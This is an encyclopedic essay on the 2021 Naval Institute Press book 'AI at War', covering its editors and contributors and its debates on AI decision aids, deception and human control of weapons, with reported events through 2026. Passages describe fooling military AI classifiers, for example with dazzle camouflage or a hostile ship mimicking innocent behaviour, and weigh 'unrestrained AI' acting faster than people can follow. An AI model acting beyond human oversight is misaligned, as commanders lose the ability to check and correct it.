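# "AI at War" (2021), the Naval Institute Press volume edited by Sam Tangredi and George Galdorisi

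## How the book came about, who wrote it and what it contains

*AI at War* is a collection of essays on what artificial intelligence (AI) can and cannot do in naval warfare. The Naval Institute Press published it on 15 April 2021 with the subtitle *How Big Data, Artificial Intelligence, and Machine Learning Are Changing Naval Warfare*. Its editors, Sam J. Tangredi and George Galdorisi, are retired US Navy captains. They intended the book for people who work in national security and for interested members of the public. According to the publisher, they use the US Navy and Marine Corps as a case study but expect the findings to apply to the other American services and to allied ministries of defence.

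The subtitle names big data, AI and machine learning, terms that people often use interchangeably. In *Algorithms of Armageddon*, a separate paper, Galdorisi and Tangredi (2021) noted that all three generally go by the brand name of AI. A question from their webinar *AI at War* (2021), held three months after the book was published, helps to tell them apart: does the Triton, an uncrewed patrol aircraft, send home countless hours of video, or does it alert an operator when it finds a ship? The video is big data, a collection too large or growing too fast for people to sort unaided. Software that picks out the ship counts as AI because it does a lookout's job. If that software derived its rules for recognising a ship from example images, rather than having engineers write them by hand, it also uses machine learning.

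The reviewer for The Naval Review (2021), a British journal, quotes the book's working definition of AI as "the capability of a machine to imitate human behaviour". The definition is broad, since it does not require the machine to understand what it is doing or the task to be difficult. The reviewer illustrates its range with two naval examples. In the first, an able seaman sees the echo of an aircraft on a radar screen and decides to start an automatic track on it in the ship's command system. A machine that made this decision in his place would be AI. So would a machine that did, at machine speed, the job of the officer who runs air defence for a whole force. That officer has to absorb the command system's data, visual reports and intelligence, consider which weapons to allocate and what the rules of engagement (the orders on when forces may fire) permit, and then issue decisions for every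 ship. The definition therefore covers both a routine console task and the judgement of a senior commander, and success with radar tracks is weak evidence that a machine could direct a fleet.

Two of the contributors, Navy lieutenant commanders Connor McLemore and Charles Clark, think the term "artificial intelligence" is misleading. They argue that algorithms emulate human intelligence but cannot be intelligent. The reviewer for the magazine *National Defense* agreed, in a review that appears online at vLex as *AI at War*. Their objection does not affect the working definition, which requires only imitation.

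### The editors

Tangredi graduated from the US Naval Academy in 1978 and became a surface warfare officer, the type of officer who serves in and commands the Navy's ships. He commanded the USS *Harpers Ferry* and headed the Strategy and Concepts Branch of the Navy Staff, according to TechConnect World's *Sam Tangredi*. His official biography, the U.S. Naval War College's *Sam J. Tangredi, Ph.D*, lists a doctorate in international relations, a posting as defence attaché in Greece, several jobs directing strategic planning, and earlier books on the future of war and on "anti-access" strategies, which defenders use to keep enemy forces out of a region.

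Tangredi joined the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, in October 2016 and became director of its Institute for Future Warfare Studies in May 2017. The college's announcement *US Naval War College establishes Leidos Chair of Future Warfare Studies* says the institute works out what equipment and abilities the Navy will probably need over the coming decades. It also names Tangredi as the first holder of the chair, from March 2019, which was established with support from the college's foundation and the technology company Leidos. He has since become editor in chief of the *Naval War College Review*, as the naval blogger CDR Salamander reported in *Sam Takes the Helm at the Naval War College Review* (2026).

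Galdorisi was a naval aviator. The NHA Historical Society's *Captain George Galdorisi USN-Ret* describes a thirty-year career that began after he graduated from the Naval Academy in 1970. He served in helicopter squadrons and commanded two of them. He later commanded the amphibious ship USS *Cleveland* and an amphibious squadron, then spent five years as chief of staff of a cruiser-destroyer group, including combat deployments aboard two aircraft carriers. In that post he also led the American delegation in military talks with the Chinese navy.

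By the time the book came out, Galdorisi was Director of Strategic Assessments and Technical Futures at the Naval Information Warfare Center Pacific. Booksellers' author notes for the book describe him as a frequent speaker and writer on the operational uses of big data, AI and machine learning. He also writes thrillers, and with Dick Couch he revived the *Op-Center* series that carries Tom Clancy's name.

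Tangredi's graduate degrees are in national security and international relations, and Galdorisi's are in oceanography and international relations. Their book looks at AI from the perspective of the people who would have to buy it, trust it and use it in combat, and leaves the technical detail of algorithms to others.

### The conference of October 2019

On 24 and 25 October 2019, the U.S. Naval War College held a conference called "Beyond the Hype: Artificial Intelligence in Naval and Joint Operations". Tangredi coordinated it, and his institute and the new Leidos chair sponsored it within the college. The book was already under way. The college reported that some of the speakers were writing for it, and Tangredi said the conference's working groups would influence the finished volume.

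The mood was wary. Lewis Duncan, the college's provost, told the audience in his welcome that AI had so far delivered less than people expected. Tangredi made fun of claims in professional journals that whoever has AI will rule the world and that existing systems are dead. He said that people have historically become excited about new technologies well before they were ready for use. He thought the Department of Defense was beginning to see that AI "might not be so easy", and added, "It's going to be hard to apply." He did not doubt the technology's promise, but he wanted the participants to help the department see how much work was needed before it could be put to practical use.

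Three of the speakers also contributed to the book. McLemore, who flew in the Navy's E-2C aircraft and had taught operations research (the mathematical study of how to plan and allocate resources), asked who would be responsible for the consequences of AI systems' actions. He called automation that may decide faster than a person can follow "unrestrained AI". William Glenney, a research professor at the college, reported that nobody had managed to put Alfred Thayer Mahan, the classic American theorist of sea power, "in a box", meaning to build a computer that could apply Mahan's strategic ideas. Robert Work, a former Deputy Secretary of Defense, gave the closing address. He worried that technologists were gaining too much influence over military leaders, but also wanted a central body to speed up American work on autonomous systems.

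The same wariness appears in the book. In their introduction, as quoted by vLex, Tangredi and Galdorisi call AI potentially the most beneficial technology of the century, but also "undoubtedly the most hyped" of the past two decades. According to the preface, the book aims to cut through that hype "to identify both the applications and the limitations of AI to naval warfighting", a phrase that the reviewer for The Naval Review quotes. The Journal of Cyber Policy's *Book Review* adds that the editors were also motivated by a feeling that naval circles had hardly discussed AI and machine learning except when somebody was asking for money.

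The book came out later than planned. At the conference, the college expected it in 2020. A later speaker biography, GovExec's *Sam J. Tangredi, Ph.D*, listed it for "Winter 2021", and the official publication date became April 2021. Some of the authors were already at work in autumn 2019, so their accounts of what AI could do are in places a year and a half older than the publication date.

### Contents and contributors

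In *AI at War*, a review of the book for the military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, Frank Hoffman (2022) counts 19 chapters between a foreword and an epilogue. Admiral James Stavridis, who had commanded American and NATO forces in Europe, wrote the foreword, and Admiral Michael Rogers, a former head of both the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, wrote the epilogue. Other reviewers counted 18 papers or 20 essays, perhaps because they treated the introductory matter differently, but 19 is preferable because the reviewer for The Naval Review also gives it. The Texas A&M University library's record for the book lists 43 pages of bibliographical references (pages 381 to 423), which leaves an average of fewer than 20 pages for each chapter.

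The chapters move from general ideas towards practice. The first two define the terms and trace the origins of the idea of a thinking machine, mentioning Aristotle, Plato, Leibniz and Turing. The reviewer for the Journal of Cyber Policy defends this background, arguing that the ideas behind AI have run through military thinking for centuries, since soldiers have always wanted to know what lies on the other side of the hill.

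More than thirty people wrote for the book, including retired admirals, former Pentagon officials, scientists and active-duty junior officers. It has 19 chapters, so many of them must have written jointly. Neither the Texas record nor a Mexican university library's record of the e-book lists the chapters, so this section relies on reviews and the contributors' own publication lists, which show who wrote seven of the chapters.

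Hoffman identifies three chapters. Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, writes about the Navy's uneven progress with crewless aircraft, ships and vehicles. Nina Kollars, of the Naval War College, writes about sailors and marines who improvise with the tools they have, in a chapter listed on Kollars's CV as "AI in the Hands of the Naval Practitioner". Adam Aycock and William Glenney ask whether AI could support a commander at the operational level of war, where staffs plan and run whole campaigns. This level lies between tactics, which concerns single engagements, and strategy, which concerns the nation's aims.

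McLemore and Charles Clark wrote "Practical Applications of Naval AI". In *The Next Revolution in Military Affairs?*, Laird (2021) reports that Harrison Schramm and Bryan Clark consider how AI might control a force of smaller units that commanders could combine in many ways. Laird also singles out Michael O'Gara's chapter on integrated fires, the coordinated choice of targets and assignment of weapons across a force. Tangredi wrote the last of the seven, on how an authoritarian state could use AI to centralise control of its forces and detect dissent at home. Ray Garbee (2021) describes this chapter in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Artificial Intelligence*, a review for the website Armchair General.

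Reviewers mention other chapters only by subject. These cover intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance; how great powers set their goals for AI; Russia and China; how to educate midshipmen, the Navy's officer cadets, for a digital war; supply; the law and ethics of autonomous weapons; and the politics of Navy budgets. The publisher also advertised several contributors whom Hoffman, Laird and Garbee do not connect with any chapter: Work; Admiral Scott Swift, a former commander of the Pacific Fleet; Antonio Siordia; William Bray and Dale Moore; and Patrick Sullivan with a team from the company Oceanit.

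Despite this range, Garbee identifies a common theme, the OODA loop of Colonel John Boyd, an American fighter pilot and theorist. In Boyd's account, a combatant observes, orients himself (works out what the observations mean), decides and acts, then observes the result and starts again. Each side tries to complete the loop faster than the other, because the slower side ends up responding to a situation that has already changed. Several contributors look for places where automation could save time, such as collating intelligence, assessing threats or handling communications, and some would also let software take on part of the commander's decision.

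Most of the book therefore comes back to command and control, or C2. SCSP's *Reimagining Command and Control* (2024), a think-tank paper, defines the core of the term as the "exercise of authority and direction by a commander over assigned forces"; the term also covers the systems the commander uses to do this. Laird thought C2, more than robots or data, was the book's real subject. The reviewer for The Naval Review took much the same view, finding a consistent theme of AI as a remedy for too much data and too little time. The main form of that remedy was decision aids, software that sorts information or proposes courses of action while a person decides.

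## Whether AI can help a naval commander decide

The editors, Galdorisi and Tangredi, favor decision aids because, they argue, combat now often moves too fast for the human brain to reach the right decision. In *Algorithms of Armageddon*, they contrast the captains of the Navy's first frigates, who often had hours or days to make a critical choice, with today's captains, who may have minutes or seconds. They see AI's main value in helping people decide better and sooner, and play down the idea of machines that fight by themselves.

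The editors' evidence is a list of accidents. In 1987 the captain of USS *Stark* did not believe that either side in the Iran–Iraq War would attack an American warship, and an Iraqi jet fired two missiles that killed 37 Americans. A year later the captain of USS *Vincennes*, with the *Stark* in mind, mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacker and shot it down, killing 290 people. The list continues to 2017, when two destroyers collided with merchant ships. In each of these cases, the editors argue, the data that might have prevented the deaths existed, but nobody had sorted and displayed it in time. But one of their own examples involves a problem that faster decisions would not have solved. In 2003 the US Army's Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft while running in automated mode, and investigators concluded that a person should have been supervising them.

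The editors use a 2017 statement by Admiral John Richardson, then Chief of Naval Operations, to place AI within the OODA loop. Richardson said the Navy had already spent heavily on observing and acting, and that AI would now let it work on orienting and deciding. The Navy had tried to improve decision-making before. In the 1980s its research office began a programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, which drew on cognitive science and led to several prototype displays. The editors think the programme was good, but that the technology to go further did not yet exist.

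### The Triton example

The MQ-4C Triton, which the editors discuss in their webinar, can stay in the air for thirty hours, and its operator has to watch video that mostly shows empty sea. The editors suggest that once software has reduced this video to pictures of ships, it should compare each ship's behavior with that expected of an innocent one. If a ship keeps to a shipping lane, has filed a voyage plan and broadcasts its identity over the Automatic Identification System (AIS), a radio system for tracking ships, the software would mark it as needing little attention. If the ship has no AIS signal or turns abruptly out of the lane, the software would alert the operator. In their briefing of July 2021, Galdorisi and Tangredi add that the aircraft might propose where to search next, based on where it has and has not found ships.

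The Triton then has to report, and an enemy who intercepts the transmission may learn that a fleet is nearby. Before launch, the commander decides how much risk of interception to accept. Software on the aircraft measures the electronic environment, compares the available communications paths and picks the one least exposed to interception. If that path is still too risky, the Triton flies back until it can reach the flagship by line-of-sight radio, or perhaps launches a smaller drone as a messenger.

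A commander aboard a flagship must decide whether to advance, wait or retreat, where to scout, and whether to ask for more forces. The editors want a decision aid that lists the options with the advantages and drawbacks of each and shows where more information would help, but they insist that it should not make the choice. They ask for more when the decision is whether to strike a person. The system should then show its level of confidence that this is the intended target, whether that confidence is based on a face, a voice or a pattern of behaviour, who else might be hurt, and the drawbacks of waiting.

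Recognising a ship on an empty sea is easier for software than advising a commander to retreat. Software can learn to recognise ships from examples, and an operator can check the answer by looking. Advice to retreat depends on a forecast of what an enemy will do, and there is no large archive of past retreats labelled with the right decisions. The editors treat giving such advice as an extension of recognising ships, and most of the sceptics' case concerns the differences between the two tasks.

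### Fires and a divided fleet

In his chapter, Michael O'Gara has the same hope for integrated fires. As quoted by Laird, he thinks AI could handle "resource priorities across domains more seamlessly", for instance by quickly settling whether a ship or an aircraft should engage a target that both can reach. He also expects it to be able to help by "initiating responses based on more accurate and timely threat assessments". Laird calls the chapter cautious, but software that initiates a response does more than offer a menu of options, as the editors propose. It is safe only if the assessments are more accurate as well as quicker.

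Harrison Schramm and Bryan Clark go further. They want their force of small, recombinable units to present an opponent with more possibilities and greater uncertainty, but its own commander faces them too. If each of ten units can take any of three tasks, there are 59,049 possible assignments, and with twenty units there are almost 3.5 billion. No staff could compare them by hand, so the proposal depends on an AI-enabled control system from the start.

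Laird objects that "the core targeting problem is not simply the speed to attack". The Navy is now preparing for rivals with nuclear weapons, so a commander in a crisis has to consider how they will interpret the loss of whatever he hits. Software might correctly rank a coastal radar as the greatest threat to the fleet, but if that radar also warns the enemy of nuclear attack, destroying it could be the worst choice available. Laird says AI could help estimate the reaction, but only if the Americans know what to look for, and he sees a "huge gap" in their understanding of the leaders in Moscow and Beijing after years of concentrating on the Middle East. He allows that faster and more accurate targeting could widen leaders' options in a crisis by giving them more confidence in those options. His objection doesn't refute O'Gara's gain in speed, but it implies that the value of that gain depends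 on political knowledge the fires system does not supply.

### Why victories at chess and Go do not carry over

Adam Aycock and William Glenney reached a more sceptical view by trying to design AI support for operational-level commanders, which they describe in their chapter, "Trying to Put Mahan in a Box". According to Hoffman, they drew more than a dozen observations from the programs that had beaten people at chess, Go and poker, because many advocates saw those wins as a preview of what AI would do in war.

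In Go, the whole board is visible and the rules never change, so a program can master the game by playing against itself millions of times, producing as much accurate data as it needs. Every game ends in a win or a loss, so the program can learn which moves tend to lead to which result, and a loss does no harm. Poker hides the opponent's cards, but the deck and the rules are still known, and the program can still practise for as long as its owners like.

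Aycock and Glenney find that war lacks nearly all of this. Timely data are hard to get, and the enemy works to obscure them. All sides can change the rules. Feedback is scarce and slow, and a commander often cannot tell which action produced which effect. Mistakes carry great risk. Finally, "the definition of success is cloudy at best", and a program cannot learn to maximise a goal that nobody has defined.

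A program could practise in simulated wars. Piedfort (2021), in *The ultimate game of chess*, described similar work at the Naval Information Warfare Center Pacific, Galdorisi's employer, where a wargaming research team was studying AI's ability to find winning moves. But a simulation still has fixed rules, and its enemy behaves as the designers imagine, so a program trained in it may learn to beat that enemy but not a real one.

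Aycock and Glenney also found plenty of existing narrow products that could support tactical tasks, but they deny that these together would bring success in a campaign. One tool might find submarines, another might schedule refuelling and a third might match missiles to targets. An admiral would still have to decide whether to use the missiles this week or save them for next month, and whether the area is worth holding at all. Aycock and Glenney found no evidence that any existing system would soon give a fleet commander a war-winning advantage. They still wanted the defence establishment to stop thinking about commercial games and start building decision systems for the operational level, to support Navy commanders and the geographic commanders who direct American forces in a whole region.

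Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, quote the chapter's remark that "AlphaGo ain't warfare, and it ain't strategy" (AlphaGo is the program that beat the leading Go players) and complain that it is not pessimistic enough. They argue that command requires abduction, finding the best explanation for a particular, perhaps unprecedented, set of facts. Machine learning works by induction, generalising from past cases, and they hold that no amount of data or computing power can turn induction into abduction. If they are right, better wartime data would do little to make AI capable of command.

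Their argument is out of date in one respect. They took machine learning to mean narrow AI and wrote that no known research programme could lead to anything more general. Large language models, which produce text in answer to almost any request, now do work that looks much like the reasoning they thought impossible. In academic year 2026 some seminars at the US Army War College used such models to help write detailed responses to students' operational plans, and War Room (2026), the college's online journal, reported "universally positive" results. Working out plausible consequences for an unfamiliar plan takes more than sorting familiar cases. Still, the students were not trying to deceive the models, and nobody could check the models' answers against a real war.

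A 2020 Brookings paper took a position between the two camps. It predicted that military AI would make human judgement more crucial, as earlier technologies had done by moving people to other parts of the decision. It also warned that automating some parts of a decision could make it harder for an organisation to decide at all.

### Deception

Tangredi himself has doubts about the hopeful case. In May 2021, a month before his paper with Galdorisi, he published *Sun Tzu Versus AI*, a prize-winning article in *Proceedings*, the US Naval Institute's journal. It describes AI as "a data spotlight in a world full of mirrors". He objects that companies developed commercial AI for settings in which hardly anyone deliberately feeds it false information. He suggests clicking on tennis racquets at an online shop, whose algorithm will soon treat you as a tennis player even if you have never held a racquet.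 The shop can ignore this problem because shoppers have little reason to mislead it, but an enemy has every reason to mislead a military system.

Tangredi thinks recent American experience conceals the danger. From the Gulf War of 1991 onwards, US forces fought opponents, among them Iraq, Serbia and the Taliban, who could not deceive American sensors on a large scale, and commanders grew used to trusting what they received. China and Russia would be far better at hiding and faking. He therefore wants the Department of Defense to ask three questions before it pays for any AI system:

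1. Will the data it depends on be available when an enemy is contesting them?
2. Will it still give reasonable help if the data are incomplete or partly wrong?
3. Can its designers make it anticipate and identify deception?

The Triton example does poorly on this test. An enemy may jam the aircraft's links or shoot it down. The software classifies a ship as innocent if it stays in a shipping lane, follows its voyage plan and transmits an AIS signal, and a hostile captain can do all three. The rule would then direct the operator's attention away from the hostile ship. A human lookout could make the same mistake, but shared software would repeat it across the fleet. Camera images of the ship's hull would offer an independent check, which fits Tangredi's view that sensors deserve at least as much money as algorithms.

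In *From AI Hype to AI Proof* (2021), the two editors observe that internet companies get much of their data free from users, while armed forces have to pay to collect and label theirs. Project Maven, the Pentagon effort to analyse drone video by computer, was a well-chosen exception because the drones had already recorded the footage.

Later writers have asked whether AI will help the side that hides as much as the side that searches. In 2022 the U.S. Naval Institute published a proposal to revive dazzle camouflage, the patterns that once made it hard for submarine captains to judge a ship's course, and adapt it to the algorithms that now scan satellite and drone images. A War on the Rocks article argued that AI could help those who want to mislead as much as those who search, or more, because it makes faking much easier.

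### Project Maven and the war with Iran

The hopeful and sceptical contributors agree that AI sorts data faster than people can, but they disagree about whether a commander at war will have enough accurate data to make the sorting worthwhile. The question was still open in 2025, when Probasco, Toner and colleagues, in *AI for Military Decision-Making*, described commanders' interest in using AI at the operational level and warned of the need to understand its limits. A large test followed in 2026.

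Project Maven began in 2017. Manson reports in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an excerpt from a 2026 book, that its leaders meant from the outset to use AI to target people and objects. The editors' own article on AI hype gives the project's purpose as searching drone video for "possible counter-terrorist targets", so it was misleading at best for their June 2021 paper to assure readers that Maven had "nothing to do with armed unmanned systems". Every branch of the US military uses the resulting platform, Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 data feeds. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets the United States could hit in a day from under 100 to 1,000, and that adding large language models had raised it to 5,000.

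US forces used the system heavily in the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 by September. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. That is about 340 a day, far below the 5,000 Manson was told of, which suggests that the speed of finding targets no longer limited the campaign. The optimists of 2021 were right about the quantity of data and the speed of processing.

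The data was not always accurate. On the first day of the war, a strike hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab; a UN mission counted 157 dead. The Chinese news site ifeng (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators: A Series of US Errors Led to the Attack on an Iranian School*, relayed American press reports about the Pentagon's inquiry. Analysts had classified the site as military years earlier. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. American analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence.

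Minab fits the editors' list of accidents because information that could have saved the children existed but did not reach the people who needed it. It also shows why Tangredi's second question matters, since the data were wrong without any enemy deception. The software's contribution is less certain. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site as a target, but the Pentagon has not published its inquiry. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command responded by tightening its procedures and using more AI, this time to verify intelligence. These checks will help only if they have access to records like the one from 2019.

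Several of the book's 2021 judgements are now out of date. Tangredi wrote that AI had shown it could simulate two human attributes, speech and visual recognition. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the Pentagon was deploying versions of the most advanced general-purpose models tuned for military use. Tangredi and Galdorisi also predicted that Congress would not keep paying for a "holistic" approach to AI, and advised the Pentagon to prove itself on one specific task. Maven did start with one task, but it has since replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems for analysing data, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026), and the Pentagon has raised its contract ceiling above $1 billion. Among the sea services, the Marine Corps expanded its Maven licences in October 2026, and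 the Coast Guard included Maven in its updated plans in November.

Aycock and Glenney's finding that only narrow tools existed is also out of date, because Central Command, a geographic command, now has a system much like the one they asked for. Their argument about tactical tools has held up better. Stanley said in September that the department was "really good" at tactical uses, but not at connecting its supply chains and logistics to prepare for a fight of 90, 120 or 180 days. That is a campaign-planning problem, and processing 13,000 targets well did not solve it.

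Tangredi's warning about an enemy skilled at deception remains largely untested, because Iran's abilities fall well short of those he attributed to China and Russia. He is still interested in the subject, and now edits the Naval War College Review, which devoted much of its spring 2026 issue to AI. The lead article was Jonathan Compton's study of American and Chinese use of AI, mass and deception.

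## Human control, naval innovation and rivalry with China and Russia

A decision aid leaves the choice to a person, but some choices at sea may have to be made too quickly for that. Connor McLemore and Charles Clark, whose chapter addresses this problem, doubt that anyone can build completely trustworthy AI. They call imperfect AI "a persistent danger to its users as well as its opponents", a line quoted in the *National Defense* review. If they are right, a navy would wait forever for a flawless system, but using an imperfect one would put its own crews at risk, as Patriot batteries did when they shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

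### McLemore's dilemma

At the 2019 conference, McLemore said the United States would need automated weapons or navigation to compete in complicated situations, and asked who would be responsible for what such systems did. According to the U.S. Naval War College, he thought it would likely be a person who understands the system and stays "in the loop", which usually means the system cannot act without that person's approval. But designers may have to slow down or simplify a system to make it understandable, and an opponent who does neither may gain the advantage.

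If missiles come over the horizon 15 miles from a ship at 600 miles an hour, the crew has 90 seconds to respond. An officer who needs 15 seconds to check each shot that the software recommends can check six at most, so a salvo of twelve will overwhelm him even if the software is right every time. Any officer can follow a simpler rule, such as "shoot at the nearest object first", but the enemy can predict it too and will send a decoy in front.

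McLemore would consider unrestrained AI, which acts too fast for people to follow, when "things are going south", the people have lost track of what is happening, and they know they cannot compete without it. Even then, he said, it would depend on the operational environment. This makes sense as a last resort, because software that is sometimes wrong is better than near-certain defeat.

People who have lost track of the situation must also judge whether it is bad enough to hand over control, and they may judge wrongly. The captain of the *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacker. A commander could reduce this risk by setting the conditions beforehand, for example by letting the software fire freely only at objects that fly faster than any airliner. That rule would have spared the Iranian passengers, but it would also have left slower attackers to human judgement.

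One of the book's central questions is whether speed outweighs understanding, and the answer depends on who sets the deadline. Defenders must respond to an incoming missile before it hits, while people planning a strike on a building can usually take another hour to check the plan. Much of the recent evidence for AI's speed concerns planned strikes. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a demonstration in which the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System to do targeting work with 20 people that had taken 2,000 in 2003. Admiral Brad Cooper wrote on X in March 2026 that AI tools can cut processes that took hours or days to seconds, but that people will always make the final decisions on what to shoot.

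Both statements can be true even if the people approving targets have little chance to understand each one. If 20 people approve as many targets as 2,000 did, each has a hundred times as many to consider. They could use the time saved to check targets, but they could just as easily use it to strike more. McLemore's argument depends on the opponent being faster, so it gives no reason to hurry when the target is fixed.

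### The editors on fear of armed robots

Galdorisi and Tangredi think the public worries too much about AI. In their June 2021 paper they blame many books and films, from *The Terminator* to *2001: A Space Odyssey*, for a general belief that intelligent machines will come to dominate people. They write that the fear is strongest when somebody uses the words AI, autonomy, unmanned and armed in the same sentence. They call the debate "shrill" and say it is keeping useful AI out of American weapons while China and Russia invest heavily. Their main example of this effect is Google's decision to stop working on Project Maven.

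Maven is a poor example, given its later role in choosing targets. The strongest objections also do not come only from people influenced by films. In early 2026 Anthropic, which builds some of the most advanced AI models, refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Pentagon responded with "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already ordered suppliers in January to accept "any lawful use" of their models.

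The editors had hoped to overcome such reluctance by explaining what military AI is for. The government has instead turned to contracts. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) told agencies to make sure no company can disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

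The editors accept that killing requires a higher standard than surveillance, and one slide in their July 2021 briefing is titled "Lethal Mission (The Bar is Higher)". Besides the intended target's face, voice and behaviour, Galdorisi and Tangredi list indirect evidence of his identity, including his association with certain people and the presence of known family members. On the same slide they ask what harm a strike might do to family members. A wife and children in the house would raise the software's confidence that it had found the right man, but would also be a reason not to strike. If the display combined everything into one score, the commander might see only the confidence. He needs separate figures for identification and likely harm. The slide lists questions without weights, which leaves him to balance the two.

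### American policy on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09, its rules on autonomous weapons, in 2012. Paul Scharre, a contributor to the book, led the working group that drafted the original, according to the introduction to Scharre's *NOTEWORTHY* (2023). The January 2023 revision, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that the people in charge can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. Weapons must also go through rigorous hardware and software checks and realistic tests. The directive does not cover mines, unguided munitions or autonomous systems that are not weapons.

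How much control this secures depends on how "appropriate" is interpreted. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a 2018 government white paper that calls it "a flexible term", because no fixed level of judgement suits every case. It could mean that an officer approves each shot, or that he chooses the area, time and kind of target and the weapon then selects and attacks individual targets. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official says the department maintains in the directive that a human operator "has always been in the loop", but requiring appropriate judgement is a weaker commitment than that.

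The directive offers an answer to McLemore's question about accountability. According to the Department of Defense's summary, it requires people who authorise, direct or operate such weapons to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. An officer who switched on unrestrained AI would therefore answer for switching it on, even if he could not follow any of its later decisions. Holding him responsible is fair only if he knew how the system was likely to fail, which he could learn only from thorough testing.

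The offices responsible for such assurance are short of people and money. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible-AI plan were still incomplete. The department's responsible-AI council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. According to Liang, the Pentagon's 2026 budget request cut funding for its independent office of operational testing by two-thirds.

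On 5 June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the early September deadline. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that a hasty update could put American troops and allies at risk, especially if it shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to use their judgement. Michael Horowitz, who was responsible for the previous update, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons, but thought Congress could usefully put the human role into law.

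The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to do so in its draft defence bill that June. According to Liang, the draft would require that a person be able to supervise the system, intervene and take manual control, and that the system keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets. It would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The House committee's version gave the Pentagon more discretion.

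The requirement for records would help with half of McLemore's dilemma. A weapon can log its reasons without slowing down in combat, and investigators could later use the log to work out what happened. The requirement for supervision is harder to reconcile with unrestrained AI, because an operator who cannot follow the decisions will not know when to intervene. The scope of such a law is also open to dispute. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complains that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

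### China and Russia

McLemore's dilemma arises only because an opponent may choose speed. The Naval Review's reviewer found the chapters on national approaches especially enlightening on this point. They show that the United States, Russia and China differ in how quickly users come to trust AI and in how far each state restrains systems that can order an attack. One chapter suggests that moral scruples are limiting Western navies' ability to "attack effectively first", and the reviewer adds that peacetime debates have not fully considered the disadvantages of such restraint in a war.

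In this account, China is building AI into forces that fight at machine speed while also investing in technology to defeat other countries' drones and AI. The second effort weakens the argument in the American debate for matching China's speed, because if the Chinese navy can blind or mislead an American system, letting that system decide faster will only make it make mistakes sooner.

Tangredi's chapter on authoritarian states covers AI as a tool of political control over both armed forces and civilians. The Journal of Cyber Policy review reports that China is "most likely" using AI to monitor the political loyalty of junior officers. The reviewer argues that Americans should not expect Russia and China to use AI as the United States would, because their governments have different relationships with their militaries.

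Such monitoring may protect Tangredi's authoritarian state from its own officers, but it could also weaken its navy in battle. If software judged loyalty correctly 90 per cent of the time in a force of 10,000 officers, 100 of them disloyal, it would flag 90 disloyal officers and 990 loyal ones. Officers who knew this would avoid anything unusual, including the kind of initiative that wins battles when communications fail. The Naval Review's reviewer gives a related warning that forces too reliant on centralised AI may suffer "operational defeat at digital speed".

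Galdorisi and Tangredi write that China and Russia are investing hundreds of billions in AI, partly to control their own citizens and partly to gain an advantage over the American military. They quote Vladimir Putin's 2017 remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, an idea Tangredi had made fun of at the conference in 2019. The two positions are compatible, since a rival can act on a false belief, but Putin's remark is better evidence of Russian ambition than of Russian ability. The combined spending figure is also weak evidence of ability, because it lumps together two countries of very different means and mixes policing at home with preparation for war.

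American officials now describe these rivals in harsher terms. The White House memorandum of June 2026 states that competitors have deployed AI and autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". It gives no examples and uses the claim to justify faster American adoption, so it does little to confirm the book's findings. It also orders the intelligence agencies to prioritise collecting and analysing foreign AI technologies, their uses and the policies governing them. Meanwhile, the "any lawful use" order has narrowed the contrast between a restrained West and unrestrained rivals, at least on the American side.

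Garbee reports that the book looks back to the nuclear agreements of the Cold War, and he thinks that model holds some promise for regulating AI on the battlefield, though agreement would be difficult. Verification would probably be the hardest part. Inspectors can count missiles, but a software change can allow a drone that once needed a person's approval to act alone. Every government has its own reasons to want a ban on AI in nuclear launch decisions, like the one in the Senate draft, but compliance would still be difficult to check from outside.

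### Who should change the Navy

Scharre's chapter sharply criticises the Navy's pace of innovation. He wants an uninhabited strike aircraft that can fly from carriers, but the Navy chose to make its MQ-25 Stingray a refuelling aircraft. Garbee's review cites the MQ-25 as a sign that automation is coming, while Scharre sees it as a retreat. A tanker lets crewed jets fly farther, but their pilots still have to enter the defended area.

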